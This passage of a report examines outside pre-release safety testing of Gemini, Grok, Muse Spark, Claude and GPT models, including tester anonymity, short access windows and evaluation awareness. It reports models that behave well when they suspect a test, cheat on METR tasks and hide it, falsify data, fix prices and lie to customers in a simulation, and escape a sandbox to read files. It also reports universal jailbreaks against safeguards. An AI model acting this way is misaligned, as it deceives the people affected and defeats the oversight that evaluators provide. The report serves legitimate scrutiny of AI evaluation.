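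Google says that the testers used their own methods and that their findings informed its decision on whether Gemini 3 Pro had reached any of the company's danger thresholds. It also says the testers' results were consistent with its internal ones in nearly every area. Without the testers' own reports, outsiders can't judge how closely the results agreed.

The same report names several outside organisations, but it doesn't link any of them to an outside test of Gemini 3 Pro. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work in a biological threat scenario more than the internet alone does. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google co-founded, coordinated the trial and paid part of its cost. The Gemini model in that trial was 2.5 Pro. Google also mentions SecureBio, whose virology questions it used in its own testing.

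A few weeks later, Google DeepMind (2025) named some of the testers in a post about its expanded partnership with UK AISI. It said that it worked with Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode "and more" to test its models, including Gemini 3. Apollo specialises in testing for deception, so it may well have produced the deception finding. But Google didn't say which tester ran which test, and readers of the safety report wouldn't come across the post.

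Google's written policies let it decide how much to involve outsiders. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for involving external parties "where required or appropriate". In a submission to the OECD, Google says it "may use additional external evaluators" if it needs their expertise to judge how close a model is to a threshold.

### Gemini 4 Argon: 217 pages and one confirmed tester

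Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*, Google first gave the model to a group of trusted cyber defenders and was working with the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access.

In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that UK AISI was evaluating Argon. This was news because the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The British government identified the tester within weeks of Argon's announcement, whereas Google took five months to do so for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the evaluation was still in progress, and some of Google's partners already had the model.

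Google's own disclosures have grown much longer. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Argon has a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety and security report. Google said it was reporting more because capabilities are advancing quickly and it owes the public greater transparency. thezvi welcomed the length but was frustrated that he often couldn't tell what a score meant, which is something an outside tester could clarify.

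The new report also weakens Google's earlier answer on deception. Google wasn't very worried when outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a tendency to deceive, because the model lacked stealth and situational awareness. Google now says it can't rule out that Argon, without safeguards, is approaching the company's threshold for those abilities. If testers found the same tendency in Argon, Google would need a different answer, such as its monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions. Readers would then have more reason to want the testers' own view. Google has also announced another model, Gemini 4 Carbon.

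### Grok 4 and Grok 4.20

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed on 20 August. xAI reported that the model far exceeded human expert baselines in biology and that its cyber skills were a significant step up from earlier models. To reassure readers about cyberattacks, it relied on outsiders: "third-party testing shows" that Grok 4 remained below a human professional at carrying out a complete attack. xAI didn't name the third party in that sentence. The finding depends heavily on which attacks the testers set and which professionals they had in mind, so it would help to know whose judgement it was.

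xAI also answered the Future of Life Institute's survey without naming its evaluators, but it described generous terms. It had shared a helpful-only or base model, and its longest period of access was more than five weeks. Evaluators could publish after a company review that might lead to redactions. They had finished before xAI deployed the model widely among its own staff, and the version released was the one that went through the final round of safety tests.

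This access appears deeper and longer than what Google described for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the survey asked only for the maximum depth and maximum length of access. Different evaluators may have had each, and the cyber tester in the card may have had neither.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) came out in April 2026. xAI says in it that third-party evaluators received an early checkpoint, which is less reassuring than its statement about Grok 4. The company has since reached Grok 4.7.

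### Muse Spark: an awkward finding with a name attached

The Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing for Llama 4, Meta's main model of 2025. Meta reported much more for its next flagship, Muse Spark. It introduced the model's safety report on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, but the report itself, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, is dated 28 April.

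Meta says in its opening summary that Apollo Research's independent testing found the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen in any model. Apollo tested a near-launch checkpoint, which often identified a scenario as an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. This is a serious problem for a safety report, since a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently with customers.

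Meta investigated and found evidence that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them related to dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch. Muse Spark's outputs expressed suspicion in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks but only 2.0% from Meta's internal tests. Meta suggested that this may be partly because some test materials were publicly available. That doesn't obviously explain Apollo's result, because Meta also says Apollo used its own internal evaluations. Because Meta named Apollo, journalists and regulators can ask Apollo about the explanation.

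Knowing who tested a model also lets readers who doubt a result look up the tester's own account, as they can for Muse Spark's cyber tests. Meta's scorecard gives the model a score of zero on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten simulated multistage attacks. The benchmark belongs to Irregular, which tested OpenAI's o3 under its former name, Pattern Labs. Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* says that the company has begun working with Meta and describes the tests, including a second set of smaller tasks on network security, finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits.

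Meta also had an external team of people try to break the model's safeguards. The team found a handful of methods that worked, and Meta says it patched most of them in its chatbot before launch.

Meta had promised further reports if it deployed Muse Spark in substantially different settings. The first version was available only inside Meta's own products. Its successor, covered in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, is also open to outside developers through an API. Researchers can therefore test it without being chosen by Meta, though only after its release. By autumn 2026 Meta had reached version 1.3.

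### What readers lose when testers are anonymous

When a company summarises an outside tester's work, it decides which findings to mention and how strongly to word them. If the tester is named, readers can ask it whether the summary is fair. Confidentiality agreements often forbid an answer, but even a refusal to comment gives readers some information. Readers can't question an anonymous tester, and if that tester thinks the summary is misleading, it would have to reveal itself to object, which might lose it a client and break a contract.

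When a report doesn't name a tester, readers also can't check the tester's record. SecureBio would damage its reputation in virology by doing careless work, while an unnamed evaluator risks little publicly if its tests are too easy. Google says that Gemini 3 Pro's testers were independent, but outsiders can't check whether investments or other contracts tie an unnamed organisation to Google.

The anonymous findings may still be accurate. Google published the deception result voluntarily, which suggests that it wasn't picking only flattering ones. Regulators may also know more than the public does, since Google and xAI both signed the safety chapter of the EU Code.

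There are some good reasons to withhold a tester's name. A group that holds a helpful-only model or a collection of dangerous questions is an attractive target for hackers, especially once they know it exists. Specialists in nuclear weapons may not want attention. A testing company may have rival developers as clients, or worry that the public will take its name in a system card as an endorsement of the model. Governments can withhold details too. For example, the British announcement about Argon didn't list every model that UK AISI was evaluating.

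Google's Gemini 3 Pro report gives no reason for omitting testers' names, and neither do the Future of Life Institute's summaries of the Google and xAI survey answers. Security or confidentiality may explain some of the omissions, but probably not those of Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode, which Google named in a blog post within weeks. Google and Meta also took part in a METR pilot in 2026, so neither objects in principle to working with a named assessor.

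A later experiment with a small Google model shows that two organisations can protect confidential material during a test and still be publicly named. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes how Google and AVERI, an institute that promotes outside auditing of AI, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks. No model had processed the questions before. Google loaded the model's parameters into a sealed computing environment, so the test could run there without Google handing over the parameters or MLCommons handing over the questions. The paper names all three organisations.

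If a tester needs anonymity, the developer can say that the tester asked for it. The developer can also state how many organisations took part, what kind they were, when they had access and whether it paid them. For example, it could write "A government laboratory had the helpful-only model for four weeks in September". That would be of very little use to a thief, and readers would learn much more from it than from "third party evaluator(s)".

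## Anthropic's Claude models: dated windows for government testers and Apollo's refusal to assess Opus 4.6

Anthropic usually names the main outside testers of its Claude models. In three system cards published between September 2025 and February 2026, it also gave the dates or length of some of their testing. Most of these testing periods lasted about a week, and one lasted three working days. Apollo Research decided it had learned too little to assess Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic published that decision.

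Anthropic's external evaluators had worked in short windows before. According to miclchen, METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, in one week.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5: access a week before launch

UK AISI received access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, one week before Anthropic released the model. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* acknowledges that UK AISI and Apollo sent in their findings "on fairly short notice". Both testers called their findings preliminary.

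They can't have spent all seven days testing, because they also had to write summaries in time for Anthropic to publish them. According to a paper by Stein and colleagues, which miclchen quotes, each had less than a week. Anthropic gives no start date for Apollo.

Anthropic says it shared "late" snapshots of the model, while UK AISI and Apollo each describe theirs as "early". Both descriptions may be fair, since a snapshot from the last weeks of training comes late in development but still before the finished model a tester might have hoped for. Anthropic says it found no significant differences between these snapshots and the released model on anything that it or the testers had studied. Neither tester mentions trying the released model, so readers have to take Anthropic's word for this.

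The results for Sonnet 4.5 looked good, with the complication that the model often noticed it was being tested. UK AISI put it in invented situations where it learned that a newer system would replace it. It acted to preserve itself about half as often as Sonnet 4 and less than a third as often as Opus 4.1. Apollo found no strategic deception in any of its runs, compared with up to 12% for other models on some tasks. But in 16.6% of UK AISI's scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 said without prompting that it was being tested, up from 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo found unambiguous references to testing 58% of the time, up from 22%.

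Apollo also noticed that, in at least some cases, Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to behave honestly when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test. Apollo published its figures but warned that it couldn't rule out that this suspicion partly explained the low rate of deception. Four months later, it faced the same problem with Opus 4.6 and declined to assess the model.

### Claude Opus 4.5: eight days in November

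According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5, UK AISI began testing an early checkpoint of the model on 13 November 2025 and spent eight days on it. These were probably calendar days, so testing would have included six working days and ended on 20 November, four days before the release. Eight working days would have lasted until release day, too late for the card, which was published that day.

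The institute tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up, in which the model works as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company. UK AISI found no sabotage by Opus 4.5 or Sonnet 4.5, though both often refused to help with safety research that they called inappropriate or concerning. It warned that it had tried only a limited set of scenarios and hadn't tested other ways for a model to cause harm.

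UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* agrees with Anthropic that the institute tested a pre-release checkpoint of Opus 4.5. Anthropic then compared that checkpoint with the released model and published the differences, which developers rarely do. The released model refused harmless requests somewhat less often and mentioned being tested somewhat more often. In UK AISI's tests without reasoning, the checkpoint had mentioned being tested 12.7% of the time, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. Because the released model did so more often than the checkpoint, some of that improvement may have disappeared by launch. Anthropic saw no significant change in behaviour related to sabotage, and expected UK AISI's tests to find none in the final model either.

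CAISI instead tested whether the model could suggest accurate protocols and new ideas for biological threats. It had a one-week window, which Anthropic says included "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming". This disclosure is unusually helpful because it separates the time CAISI had the model from the time it spent red-teaming it. But Anthropic doesn't say what CAISI found. Anthropic does report a finding from a biosecurity expert, whom it doesn't name, who questioned the model for two days. Unlike earlier models, Opus 4.5 produced some creative ideas for enhanced biological threats that the expert considered credible. Anthropic called this a preliminary early warning sign.

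Anthropic says that, between them, UK AISI and CAISI assessed weapons, cyberattacks, misalignment and the model's safeguards. It gives testing periods only for UK AISI's work on misalignment (eight days) and CAISI's work on biology (one week). UK AISI's specialists in bypassing safeguards may have had more or less than eight days.

### Claude Opus 4.6: three working days

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), UK AISI spent three working days testing an early checkpoint for sabotage of safety research, about half the working time it apparently had with Opus 4.5. The institute could reuse scenarios it had already built, so it could test more in three days than if it had needed new ones. It again found no sabotage.

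Anthropic also reports that UK AISI later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model. This was an improvement on Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic said only that it expected the conclusions to hold. The extra check may not have been much work for the testers, since checking whether a later version behaves similarly should take less time than a fresh evaluation.

Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5, but UK AISI found that it was better at recognising tests. When asked which of two conversations was an evaluation, Opus 4.6 chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 50% by chance. When shown a single evaluation, it identified it as a test 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic accepted that the model is good at telling tests from real use and "is not consistently forthright"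 about it.

These percentages aren't comparable from one card to the next. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 16.6% of UK AISI's scenarios in September and 26.5% in November (without reasoning), but 11.4% in the tests published with Opus 4.6. The institute had changed its tests in between. UK AISI warned in September that the figures were useful for comparing models in the same round of tests, not as rates for ordinary use.

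CAISI had one week to test the model's cybersecurity capabilities. With other US government partners, it gave the model hundreds of challenges to solve alone and had it help human experts with real tasks. They found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in open and closed source software, which CAISI planned to report to the maintainers. Anthropic doesn't specify the model version in that passage. It says in the card that evaluations refer to the final version unless otherwise stated, so CAISI presumably had the released model or something very close to it. An explicit statement would be safer, because Anthropic's biology red-teamers used an earlier, helpful-only checkpoint.

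In *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, thezvi objected that Anthropic now released a model every month or two and gave outsiders "only days" to test it, which was not enough, though he would probably have been fine with the release if the testing had been done properly. Anthropic's staff also worked "under time pressure" and used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software for its own evaluations. Anthropic admitted that a misaligned model could use this to influence its test results, but thought the risk was small for this model. Even a small risk of this kind is a good reason to want outside testers who use their own software and have enough time to check the model.

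### Apollo gives no assessment

Apollo received an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second on Monday 26 January, ten days before the launch. Anthropic doesn't say when Apollo stopped work. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time than these dates suggest.

In preliminary testing, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, meaning no flagrant case of the model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. But the model often said it thought it was being evaluated. Apollo therefore believed it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. It expected these to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment.

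Apollo's statement doesn't describe the missing experiments, but one possible approach, building scenarios that the model treats as real, would be slow. Testers need to invent a believable company, with files, emails and a history, and they can find out whether it is convincing only by running the model in it. If the model's output describes the scenario as staged, they have to work out what gave it away and try again.

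Another approach is to measure how much suspecting a test changes the model's behaviour. Testers could compare runs where the model mentions a test with runs where it doesn't, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, as UK AISI's results suggest Opus 4.6 sometimes does. A cleaner method is to suppress the model's internal signals of being tested and see whether it behaves worse. Anthropic did this for both Opus models. An outside group would need white-box access, which Apollo has argued evaluators should have, and time to learn which signals to suppress.

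UK AISI published findings about Opus 4.6, although it acknowledged that evaluation awareness complicated its results too. This may be partly because its tests were harder to recognise. It had built software that makes simulated sessions resemble real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Opus 4.6 rarely mentioned being evaluated in those sessions. The two organisations may also have had different checkpoints of the model. But since both faced the same problem, Apollo seems to have applied a stricter standard for publishing than UK AISI did, and a stricter one than it had used for Sonnet 4.5.

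### Why "no assessment" isn't "no problem found"

Suppose you think there is a one in ten chance that a model is misaligned. You give it a test that an aligned model would always pass and that a misaligned model would pass half the time if it didn't realise it was being tested. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about one in nineteen.

Now suppose a misaligned model would recognise the test and behave well until it was over. It would pass every time, just like an aligned model, so after a pass you should still put the chance at one in ten. The transcripts from the two tests could look equally clean.

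An evaluator that reports "no problem found" is implying that the model didn't recognise the test. Apollo worried that Opus 4.6 may have recognised its tests, and said so. Such awareness weakens every other test that the model could recognise, including Anthropic's own. It isn't a finding against the model, because an honest model might notice a clumsy test and mention it, and a model that announces its suspicions is easier to deal with than one that keeps quiet.

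Bad behaviour is harder to dismiss as an act than good behaviour. Andon Labs, which runs a simulated vending machine business managed by models, reported that Opus 4.6 achieved the best score so far while fixing prices with competitors and lying to customers about refunds. If the model suspected a simulation, the suspicion didn't make it behave well. It might have made it behave worse, since a model that thinks the customers are imaginary may see no harm in cheating them. Andon Labs found this behaviour while mainly testing how well the model could run a business.

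Anthropic presented Apollo's decision fairly. It gave Apollo its own heading in the alignment chapter and began by saying that the work "did not yield conclusive results". It then printed a summary that Apollo had co-written and endorsed, which ends with a warning that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model. Anthropic could have left Apollo out of the card, or reported only that Apollo had found no egregious misalignment, which would have been true but very misleading.

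The card omits how many days Apollo had and how many it would have needed. Anthropic arguably should have waited if one more week would have been enough. If Apollo needed six months, a short delay would not have helped, and the better remedy would be to involve evaluators long before the model is finished. An evaluator working inside the company, as METR agreed to do at Anthropic in autumn 2026, could start that early. Anthropic released the model without Apollo's assessment, and Apollo had no power to delay the release.

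### Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10, then 6 of 10

Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave the model only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity, because it was so much more capable than its predecessors. Outside evidence mattered more than for an ordinary release, since most researchers couldn't try the model themselves.

According to hugobowne's *Overview*, a summary of the card, external testers confirmed that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a private cyber range from start to finish. A cyber range is a simulated computer network where people or models can practise attacks. The result shows only that the model succeeded at least once.

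UK AISI reports in its own publications that an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the institute's simulated network attack in 3 of 10 runs. A newer checkpoint, tested later, completed it in 6 of 10. Both figures are correct for "Claude Mythos Preview", so quoting either one without the checkpoint could mislead readers by a factor of two.

That difference would matter to a company defending its network. If an attack succeeds 30% of the time and the attacker tries three times, at least one attempt succeeds about 66% of the time. At 60%, that rises to about 94%. A defender who relied on the 30% figure after partners had received something like the newer checkpoint would have underestimated the risk.

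Ten runs per checkpoint is a small sample, though. If the two checkpoints were equally good at the attack, a gap of three or more successes would appear by chance roughly a quarter of the time. The figures therefore don't prove that the newer checkpoint was better, although further training makes that plausible. Readers still need to know which checkpoint produced which score. If the checkpoints differ, mixing up the scores gives the wrong rate. If they don't, the best estimate is the combined score of 9 of 20.

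### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Opus 5

The question of versions is more complicated for the next generation because Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners.

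An outside tester with the right checkpoint could therefore still produce a result that applies to only one of the two products, so a report on this model should state both the checkpoint and the configuration. UK AISI was able to test Mythos 5, even though the model had been restricted to selected US organisations after a government review, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

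Anthropic again named UK AISI in its card for Opus 5, crediting the institute with external cyber range testing in the summary of its cyber results. The summary gives no dates for the tests. It reports that Opus 5 had become better at finding software vulnerabilities but was substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

The summary in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is vaguer. Anthropic says that "a partner" saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and said it was reporting it for transparency. The summary doesn't name the partner, so readers can't ask it, for instance, whether the model had any indication that the files were off limits.

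Anthropic releases models so often that longer testing windows would be hard to arrange. By 2 October, when Anthropic (2026) updated its Transparency Hub, which summarises its models, it had reached Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. It had released at least a dozen models or pairs of models in about a year. A government institute that tested each one for the EU Code's suggested 20 business days would need roughly a full-time team for Anthropic alone.

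### Mythos 5.1: no British test before release

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to UK AISI before the launch, although it had given access to similar American organisations. British officials feared "a wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

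Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes him and Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights. Newton-Rex argued that an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The American lawyer Preston Byrne instead blamed Britain's rules on online speech.

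Brundage's worry is reasonable, because two testers with different methods can catch different problems. With Opus 4.6, the British testers looked for sabotage, while CAISI found new software vulnerabilities. If only CAISI tests a model, readers lose the evidence that the British testers would have collected.

It isn't clear why Anthropic left UK AISI out. eWeek reports that Anthropic had recently paused some external cyber evaluations after a security incident and was still reviewing transcripts from UK AISI. The pause might explain a delay, but not why American testers got access and British testers didn't. The White House's reported request to hold new models back from British testers would explain that better, if it was already in force. However, UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days earlier, so not every American company had cut off its access.

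## OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra: deeper access in 2026 and its limits

OpenAI released three flagship models between April and September 2026 and named outside testers for each. Several testers had deeper access than METR had for GPT-5 in 2025, including versions of the models that refused less often and, in METR's case, reports of misbehaviour inside OpenAI. But deeper access didn't always produce firmer findings. METR couldn't get a measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol that it trusted, and Apollo said its results for GPT-6 Astra were weak evidence either way. OpenAI rarely disclosed how long the testers had.

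### GPT-5.5: five named testers and one set of dates

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), dated 23 April, covers work by five named evaluators.

| Evaluator | Subject | Version | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biology | Two pre-release checkpoints, with biological content filters off | 2 to 9 April |
| CAISI | Biology and cyberattacks | A "representative launch checkpoint" and one with reduced refusals | Not given |
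| UK AISI | Cyberattacks and cyber safeguards | For cyberattacks, the same two kinds of checkpoint as CAISI; for safeguards, a version with a configuration fault | Not given |
| Irregular | Cyberattacks | "GPT-5.5", with no checkpoint specified | Not given |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | A representative checkpoint of the final model, compared with an earlier one | Not given |

METR isn't on the list. It had assessed GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for their ability to speed up AI research, but the chapter on that subject in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 report contains only OpenAI's own tests.

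UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards that works on many different requests. This one worked on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't verify that the final set-up was effective because of "a configuration issue" in the version OpenAI provided.

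To reassure readers, OpenAI says that the final safeguards blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from a separate series of outside tests. It doesn't name the organisations that ran those tests, so readers can't question them. UK AISI, the named tester that had broken the safeguards, couldn't check the repair. The fault was probably an honest mistake, and OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing it. With a few more days before launch, OpenAI could presumably have sent UK AISI a corrected version.

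OpenAI and Digital Watch report different UK AISI scores for GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that the model solved 66.7% of the institute's expert-level cyber tasks on a single attempt, the second-highest score of any model, and completed a simulated attack on a company network in 1 of 10 runs. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the institute's figures as 71.4% and 2 of 10, and OpenAI's card for its next model also uses 2 of 10. The gap between the two percentages is well within the margin of error, but the higher one puts GPT-5.5 ahead of Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 68.6%. UK AISI may have repeated its tests or received a later checkpoint.

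### SecureBio's week in April

OpenAI's account of SecureBio's work is the most precise in the GPT-5.5 card. It gives the dates, the number of checkpoints and the state of the filters. OpenAI also notes that the checkpoints differed slightly from the released model, on which SecureBio planned to repeat its tests.

SecureBio's own published report confirms the dates and describes some of the work. In addition to SecureBio's automated tests, three biologists with doctorates questioned the two checkpoints by hand for about 22 hours in total, roughly one working day each. The window contained six weekdays, with Easter weekend in the middle. It closed two weeks before the release, which left time for SecureBio to examine a later version if OpenAI had wanted that.

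Neither account mentions payment or whether OpenAI had to approve SecureBio's report. OpenAI also doesn't explain how the tested checkpoints differed from the released model.

SecureBio's access was limited even with the filters off, because the model could still refuse. It refused so many of the protein design tasks that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the rest. CAISI had a checkpoint with reduced refusals, which might have solved this problem, but SecureBio apparently didn't. OpenAI later gave SecureBio a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol to test.

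The two accounts differ on how GPT-5.5 compares with its predecessor. OpenAI's summary says the checkpoints had "stronger guardrails" than the previous leading OpenAI model. SecureBio says the checkpoints' tendency to steer dangerous questions towards safer answers was "consistent with" GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.4 on SecureBio's test of refusing harmful requests, but SecureBio drew no conclusion from this because GPT-5.4 had been tested with its filters on.

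SecureBio also found that rewording a request could weaken a refusal, and that some refusals contained useful information anyway. OpenAI left out both points but kept SecureBio's most worrying conclusion, that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". Much of the wording in the two documents is nearly identical, so the claim about stronger guardrails may come from an earlier draft by SecureBio. But readers could notice the difference only because SecureBio published its own report.

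### GPT-5.6 Sol: what METR received

METR evaluated another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and published its report on 26 June (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR API access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version, which presumably had some or all of its safeguards removed. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought.

OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its own agent scaffold, for outside assessors. The guide was useful because METR could not complete a fair comparison with Codex when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's pilot of wider risk reports, shared other benchmark scores, and told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved inside the company.

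METR doesn't say how long it had any of this, whereas its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max included a day-by-day log. Its account of its time with Sol is therefore less detailed, even though it learned more about Sol than about the earlier model.

### Three answers to one question

METR tried to measure Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, but often had trouble deciding what counted as a success.

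METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested on its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) when it counted cheating as failure, as it normally does. When it discarded the runs with cheating, the estimate rose to 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours). When it counted cheating as success, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

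The same runs can produce such different estimates because METR can score cheating in three ways. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 40 hours. It solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. If METR counts cheating as failure, the model succeeded on 20% of the tasks, and its time horizon is well under 40 hours. If METR discards the cheating runs, the model succeeded on two of the remaining four, or 50%, and its time horizon is about 40 hours. If METR counts cheating as success, the model succeeded on 80%, and its time horizon is much longer than 40 hours.

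None of the three methods is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks without a shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model for finding an answer that a real project wouldn't contain. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The choice mattered much less for earlier models. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success had raised METR's estimate by only about half.

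Deeper access couldn't show what would have happened if the model hadn't cheated. Raw reasoning can help METR discover that a model cheated, but not how it would have done otherwise. A version that refuses less may cheat just as often. To find out, METR would have had to close the loopholes or reword the instructions, which it thinks can affect how often a model cheats, and then rerun the tests. This is slow work, so it would help to know whether METR had a week or a month.

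METR still concluded that Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. Because the independent measurement had failed, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, which suggested that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models. The judgement was reasonable and METR explained openly how it reached it, but it depended partly on the developer's own numbers. METR was also working under the same kind of confidentiality agreement as before, with OpenAI approving the report.

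### Was the cheating a good sign?

OpenAI noticed Sol cheating and concealing what it had done, and told METR. METR found this somewhat reassuring, taking it as a sign that OpenAI would also catch more serious misbehaviour, such as a model systematically seeking power.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* suggests that a finding by Apollo complicates this. Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or may have recognised them without saying so.

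METR's argument works best for misbehaviour that is as easy to spot as the cheating. OpenAI's success in catching clumsy concealment is weak evidence that it would catch skilful concealment. METR seems to accept this, since it says it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved less, because that model could have learned to evade detection. It adds that an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't rule this out, as doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

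The 9 July edition of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) summarises METR's findings and links to the full report, but omits all three time horizons. OpenAI suggests that the cheating may come from training the model to be more persistent. UK AISI saw less of a change than METR did. In its cyber tests, Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. The two sets of tests may have offered different opportunities to cheat, which is a reason to have more than one tester.

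### Better access to the safeguards

OpenAI names SecureBio, Irregular, UK AISI, METR and Apollo as evaluators of GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no dates for their work. It doesn't name the "four private red teaming organizations" that tested the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June. CAISI had its own entries on biology and cyberattacks in the GPT-5.5 card but has none in the corresponding parts of the GPT-5.6 Sol card. OpenAI doesn't say there whether CAISI tested the model.

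The private testers and UK AISI had grey-box access to the safeguards. They could read the chain of thought of the AI monitor that checks Sol's answers, and immediately see how OpenAI's classifiers (automatic filters for dangerous content) labelled each attempt. UK AISI also had the exact wording of the policies the monitor enforces.

With this access, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Real attackers would probably need longer because they wouldn't have such detailed feedback. The result is still clear, because a single working jailbreak proves that the safeguards can be bypassed. METR was trying to establish the limit of what Sol could do, which no single run can prove.

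OpenAI may not have a single access window to report for UK AISI. In an earlier account of the partnership, it described the institute's testing of its biological safeguards as ongoing work that wasn't tied to any one launch. OpenAI could still publish the dates of each round of testing.

### GPT-6 Astra: Apollo's three days

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published for the launch, mentions external jailbreak testing but names no evaluator. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits UK AISI, Apollo and Gray Swan, a company that tests how well AI systems resist attack.

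Apollo had access to a near-final version of the model for three days and could read large amounts of its chain of thought on two of them. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both figures, especially the less flattering two-day one.

In that time, Apollo ran one simulated research task 10,000 times with Astra, which falsified data in 17 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Chance is unlikely to explain Astra's low rate over so many runs, but the model may have behaved well because it recognised the test. At the highest reasoning setting, it showed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the "limited evaluation window", Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about its alignment. The remark about the window is the closest thing to a complaint about time in OpenAI's accounts of outside testing for these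 models. Apollo had reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 seven months earlier.

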